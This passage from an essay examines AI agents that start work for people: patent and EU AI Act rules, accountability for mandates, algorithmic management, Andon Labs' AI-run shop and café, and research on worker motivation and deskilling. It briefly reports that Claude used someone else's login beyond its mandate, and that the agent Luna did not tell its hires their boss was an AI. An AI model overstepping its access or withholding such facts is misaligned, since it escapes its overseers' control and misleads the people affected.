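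Patent law is stricter about human involvement, because it gives credit for an idea. Stephen Thaler applied for patents on two inventions and named his AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that an inventor must be a natural person. The US patent office's guidance of November 2025 treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment, and requires that a person conceived the invention. That person must have had a definite idea of the complete invention, not just a general goal or research plan.

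People who set a broad objective can be responsible for the result without counting as its inventors. If the manager asks the agent to stop bottles from jamming, and the agent designs a new guide rail that no person conceived, the company cannot patent the rail in the United States. But if the rail comes loose and injures somebody, the company is unlikely to escape responsibility by saying that it only set the goal.

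The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to let people understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Companies that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This would rule out the arrangement with the shift supervisor if the plant's agent were high-risk. The agent probably would be high-risk if it chose which technician to send by rating how each of them behaves at work. The Act does not require a person to choose every task.

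These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for such uses from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028.

### Authorising a mandate

People can answer for work without setting every objective. Employers already answer for repairs that technicians start on their own, and the company has to pay for a bearing that its software ordered overnight. Setting the objective themselves did not make the people who turned the dial towards profit more honest.

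A person has to authorise the mandate. For her authorisation to count, she must understand roughly what the mandate lets the agent do, know that she will have to answer for the results, and be able to narrow the mandate or stop the work. A manager who allows repairs costing up to 500 euros on one production line can meet these conditions. He can describe the worst likely outcome and explain why he accepted the risk. If he tells the agent to "improve the plant", he can say little in advance about what he is authorising. He still answers for the result, but mainly for having given such a vague instruction.

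An agent sometimes goes outside its mandate, as Claude did when it used somebody else's login. Nobody authorised that, so nobody can answer for it as their own decision. The company then has to explain why the agent could reach the login and why no check stopped it. These are omissions, like the failure to notice the bearing. Before the agent starts work, somebody should have the job of preventing them.

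## What becomes of human workers when machines start the work?

When an AI agent at a bottling plant detects a fault overnight, it chooses the repair, opens a work order and puts it ahead of the technician's other jobs. She finds the order on her screen in the morning and does the repair. Frederick Taylor's planning offices also separated deciding from doing, but people made the decisions. In warehouses and delivery work, software already commonly picks the tasks that people carry out.

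### Algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of software for work that managers used to do, such as assigning tasks, checking workers' pace and rating their performance. In a warehouse, a hand-held scanner shows a picker which shelf is next, and the system records how long she takes. A delivery app offers a courier an order and suggests a route. UVA Darden, an American business school, says Uber and Lyft run their daily operations essentially without human managers.

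A courier can sometimes turn down an order, but a warehouse picker has almost no choice left, because the system sets the task and the route, and its pace targets set most of the timing. Yet the company, not the software, set the objective when it decided that parcels should leave within hours and that it would judge pickers by items per hour.

The practice has spread well beyond such jobs. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms in six countries, published in 2025, about 90% of the American firms and 40% of the Japanese ones used at least one tool of this kind. Most managers thought the tools improved their decisions, but some worried that nobody was clearly accountable, that they could not follow the tools' logic, and that workers' health had too little protection.

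*Pain Points*, a 2023 survey of 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers by Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto, gives some support to the last worry. It found that 41% had been injured on the job and 69% had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. The survey can't separate the effect of the software from that of heavy lifting or high targets, which a human supervisor could also impose.

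Interviews show more clearly how workers lose discretion. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers about AI systems they used in their jobs. One crew member at a chain said somebody now comes in once a week to check that staff are following the scheduling system. A recruiting director could in theory ignore the AI's recommendation, but only those who ignored it had to justify their decision to the team.

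Another crew member wondered why the system always put the same colleague at the bar. He suspected it rewarded speed but had no way to find out. He also missed talking to managers and colleagues, since there was less reason to talk once the system assigned the work. Those conversations had been a way to ask for exceptions and learn how the place ran.

A supply-chain analyst disagreed, saying that people who ignore the system break the plan for everybody else. Both men may be right, because the schedule depends on people following it, but they cannot see why it is a good one.

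Workers under such systems still show initiative, but they use some of it to get around the systems. Lee and colleagues cite research on warehouse workers who play "work games", undermining the metrics while appearing to comply. Frese and Fay would not call this personal initiative unless it could benefit the company.

### AI agents that hire and direct people

Most scheduling software fills slots that people have defined. In 2026, a few AI agents received much broader mandates, including the right to recruit staff.

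Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, leased a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna was told to open a store and make a profit. It chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours. The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?* reports that Luna also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and offered jobs to about half of them. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) adds that Luna didn't at first tell the people it hired that their only boss would be an AI, and that it failed to schedule anyone for opening day.

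The founders gave Luna the objective of making a profit, but for them profit was only a sub-goal. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), they said they wanted to find out what such an agent can and cannot handle, and did not expect the shop to be lucrative. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*.

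Luna also had less freedom than the founders' phrase "full autonomy" suggests. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs staff approved significant purchases, and Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, describes taking strategic uncertainties to a "Board".

In August the shop dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People started and finished the process, although headlines described it as the first time an AI had fired a person. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It recommended parting ways with the employee only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Staff at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, presents the case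 as an example of agents' difficulty in acting without a direct prompt.

The accounts differ on what happened before that. Stan reports months of warnings and extra training, but Entrepreneur reports that Luna responded to 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries".

One employee told the New York Times that Luna was probably the most lenient boss she had ever had, but that she had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things. Andon Labs also set up a café in Stockholm with an agent called Mona in charge. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. In both places, employees took on the unassigned job of catching their manager's mistakes. The shop's staff could speak frankly because Andon Labs employed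 them itself and guaranteed their pay. Workers whose shifts depended on the agent might have been less willing to object.

RentAHuman, a website launched in early 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical errands. People list their skills and hourly rates, and an agent can search for somebody nearby, assign a task and pay in cryptocurrency. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that one agent offered $100 to anybody who would hold up a sign saying that an AI had paid them to do it, and describes the site as probably a gimmick. Soon after the launch, the site claimed to have more than 81,000 people and around 80 active agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*.

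It is often impossible to tell who wanted these errands done. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* (2026) found that in many cases people still seemed to be setting up or testing the tasks. By December 2026, RentAHuman's own page, *Hire humans for any task*, claimed over 787,000 profiles and told customers "You set the budget", which suggests RentAHuman also expects people to post tasks themselves.

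| Case | What the software chose | Who set the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picking | The next item, the route and the pace | The company |
| Andon Market | Brand, stock, prices, staff and shifts | The founders |
| Stockholm café | Supplies and whom to recruit | Andon Labs, as far as the reports show |
| RentAHuman | Whom to hire, for which errand | Often unclear, but in many cases apparently a person |

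An AI and a human can manage workers together. BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?* describes an earlier small trial in which an AI manager got employees to plan their workdays in advance 44% of the time, a human manager 45%, and the two together 72%. The combination barely improved on-time logins, which were 46% with both, 42% with the AI alone and 44% with the human alone.

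### What workers want

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt to ask workers themselves. Between January and May 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks done mainly on computers. Workers first talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview, then rated only the tasks they knew well. Separately, 52 AI experts judged what current systems could do, with at least two experts for every task.

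Both groups used a five-level Human Agency Scale, which describes how much a person takes part in a task. The bottling plant examples are illustrative.

| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The AI agent handles the task entirely on its own | Sorting a year of stoppage records |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input for the best results | Drafting the monthly order for spare parts |
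| H3 | Human and agent are equal partners and do better together than either alone | Diagnosing a fault that keeps coming back |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task | Rewriting a safety procedure |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement | Settling a dispute with a glass supplier |

Workers wanted a higher level of human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of the tasks. The two groups agreed on 26.9%, and workers wanted less human involvement for the remaining quarter. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the agent. The experts judged that an agent could already do most tasks alone in 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

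Workers wanted automation on balance for 46.1% of tasks, even after the survey had asked them to think about losing their jobs and whether they enjoyed the task. In arts, design and media, the share was only 17.1%.

Shao and colleagues treat workers' ratings as the involvement workers desire, but the survey question was how much collaboration "would be needed" to do the task effectively. Some of the gap between workers' and experts' ratings may therefore exist because workers underestimate AI, not because they want to keep their tasks. The experts also agreed only moderately with one another, and both sets of ratings date from early 2025, before the current generation of agents.

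The scale also doesn't measure who starts the work. An insurance clerk may be essential to every claim she assesses, which would put her at H5, while software decides which claim she opens next. A plant manager may set the target for a task at H1 and do nothing else. A worker who asks for a high level on this scale is asking to stay involved in the task, not to choose it.

A smaller study, *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026), is more relevant to the question of choice. In it, 202 American workers gave 620 ratings of 171 tasks from their own occupations. Five of the questions came from the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", including whether the task felt pointless and whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing it.

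When a task's meaninglessness score was one standard deviation higher, workers' desire to hand it to an AI was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale, and the need they saw for human collaboration was about 0.22 lower. The tasks people found meaningful often involved decisions with visible results, such as planning a fundraising event. One nurse found ordering and interpreting tests highly purposeful, but recording vital signs less so.

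So workers seem most willing to give up the tasks in which they decide least. But the same people rated meaning and automation in one sitting, and someone fed up with a piece of paperwork may have rated it poorly on every question. Ghia and colleagues also warn that a task can feel pointless and still matter. For example, patients are in danger if nobody records their vital signs correctly.

Workers need different things from an AI depending on its role in the decision. Lee and colleagues found that doctors, who kept the final decision, wanted to know when a system might be unreliable. Bank staff had to explain loan decisions the system had made, so they wanted reasons they could pass on to the customer and ways to correct a decision that ignored, for example, a bankruptcy after a natural disaster. Workers who took direction from a system wanted to see and challenge patterns in its assignments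 over weeks, because a single assignment tells them little.

The bank workers had to answer for decisions that the system made, a problem Lee and colleagues call "accountability-authority asymmetry" and one similar to Elish's crumple zones. But all the doctors in the sample used systems that gave advice, while all the bank workers used systems that made decisions, so this 16-person study cannot separate the effect of the AI's role from the effect of the profession.

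### Does working with AI reduce motivation?

In Frese and Fay's research, workers with little control lost initiative. If the same happens to workers who take their tasks from software, a company that lets only people set objectives may find after some years that few of them propose any.

No experiment has directly tested what happens to workers when machines start the work, but several have measured motivation. In 2025, Wu and colleagues published four online experiments with 3,562 participants. Some participants used generative AI for a first task, such as drafting an email or writing a performance review, and then did a different task alone, while others worked alone throughout. The AI improved the work on the first task, but the improvement did not carry over to the second. Participants who switched from using AI to working alone felt more in control again, but their interest in the work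 for its own sake fell by about 11% on average and their boredom rose by about 20%.

But in a field experiment the same year, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Those with AI reported more excitement and enthusiasm, and less anxiety and frustration. The two results can both be true, because Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked about work with the AI, while Wu and colleagues found the drop after people went back to working without it. Staff who always have the AI might never experience the drop.

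Both experiments were short, and the researchers assigned the tasks, so participants had no chance to start anything of their own. The results are relevant to one of the motives in Parker and colleagues' model, the "reason to" act. I would conclude from them only that AI can reduce the enjoyment that often prompts initiative, not that it reduces initiative itself.

Whether people keep the work they enjoy depends on who divides it. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, a paper from November, had 800 Americans play a manager who gives each project either to a human worker or to an AI. Every participant made 63 choices, knowing how accurate each worker would be and how much more or less the human would enjoy the project than his or her usual task. Collins and colleagues described the choices with the model

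P(human) = σ(β₀ + β₁·Δ + β₂·ρ)

where Δ is the human's accuracy minus the AI's, ρ is the human's enjoyment, and σ converts the sum into a probability. The ratio β₁/β₂ says how many points of enjoyment make up for one point of accuracy.

In the first experiment, with 200 people, the ratio was 3.46, so if the AI was 10 points more accurate, the human worker had to enjoy the project about 35 points more to make up for it. Participants gave more weight to sparing somebody an unpleasant task than to granting a pleasant one. The other 600 people also learned how much was at stake, and the ratio rose from 2.96 for low stakes to 6.11 for high stakes.

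Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models. Most also took enjoyment into account, and at low stakes 17 gave it more relative weight than people did. At high stakes 19 gave it less, and for five it never outweighed accuracy. If a plant used such a model to divide the work, the technician might keep the pleasant small jobs and lose every important one that the AI did slightly better.

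The participants were not real managers and didn't have to face a bored worker the next day. They also knew in advance how enjoyable and how accurate everything would be, which a real manager has to guess.

### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with automated factories and aircraft in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what they can because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave the operators with the remaining tasks, which in practice are watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching a display on which almost nothing happens. They also lose skills they don't use, and they need those skills most when they take over, when something unusual has gone wrong.

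Bainbridge added that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, experience the next generation would not have. Better automation gives people fewer chances to practise, so the most successful systems may need the most investment in training.

The same reasoning applies to people who stay on to set objectives. The technician chose to halve the plant's stoppages because she had spent years walking the lines and knew which stoppages mattered and which were preventable. If the agent finds every fault and she carries out its orders, she gradually loses that knowledge. A successor who has only ever worked from the agent's list may have full authority to set a target without knowing which one is sensible, and would also struggle to notice if the agent's priorities had gone wrong.

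Recent evidence suggests that workers can lose skill after AI is introduced. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. It also measured how well doctors notice a problem, which is a different skill from deciding what a hospital should aim for.

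Beginners may never acquire the skill in the first place. In a 2026 experiment by the Anthropic researchers Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later test, compared with 67% for the others. Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who had it write the code. A doctor in Lee and colleagues' study said that the tools had been too opaque to learn from during her training, so she developed her judgement first and learned to use them later.

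Evidence against the irony comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support workers who received suggested replies from an AI. During outages, workers who had used the system were still faster than before they got it, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions. They had read each suggestion and decided whether to send it, which kept them practising. A technician who receives a finished work order gets much less practice in finding faults.

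Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a while in every shift, or to train them on simulators. The plant could leave one line without the agent's alerts, or have the technician write down what she thinks is wrong before she opens the agent's list. Either way, she will sometimes miss a fault that the agent would have caught.

### Time for other objectives

Some of the tasks that machines start are no loss to anyone. Few people want to read 10,000 vibration values a day, and someone who spends the day doing so has little time to ask why the bottles keep breaking. When workers in Shao and colleagues' survey were open to automating a task, their most common reason, given in 69% of responses, was that it would free time for more valuable work.

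Workers who save time with AI may not use it to take on different work. In an experiment reported in 2025, Eleanor Dillon and colleagues randomly gave an AI tool to some of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Those who used it spent about two hours less a week on email and worked less outside normal hours, but the researchers found no change in the mix of tasks people did. Manuel Hoffmann and colleagues found a different response among open-source programmers, who largely choose their own work. With access to an AI assistant, the programmers did more coding and less project management, and they explored more new projects.

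The comparison is loose because the tools and the jobs differed, but it fits the expectation that saved time gives people room to choose only if they already had the authority to choose. If the agent's monitoring saves the technician an hour a day, the company can fill that hour with more of the agent's work orders, and she will then choose less than she did before. Or it can ask her to spend the hour working out what the plant should be trying to fix.
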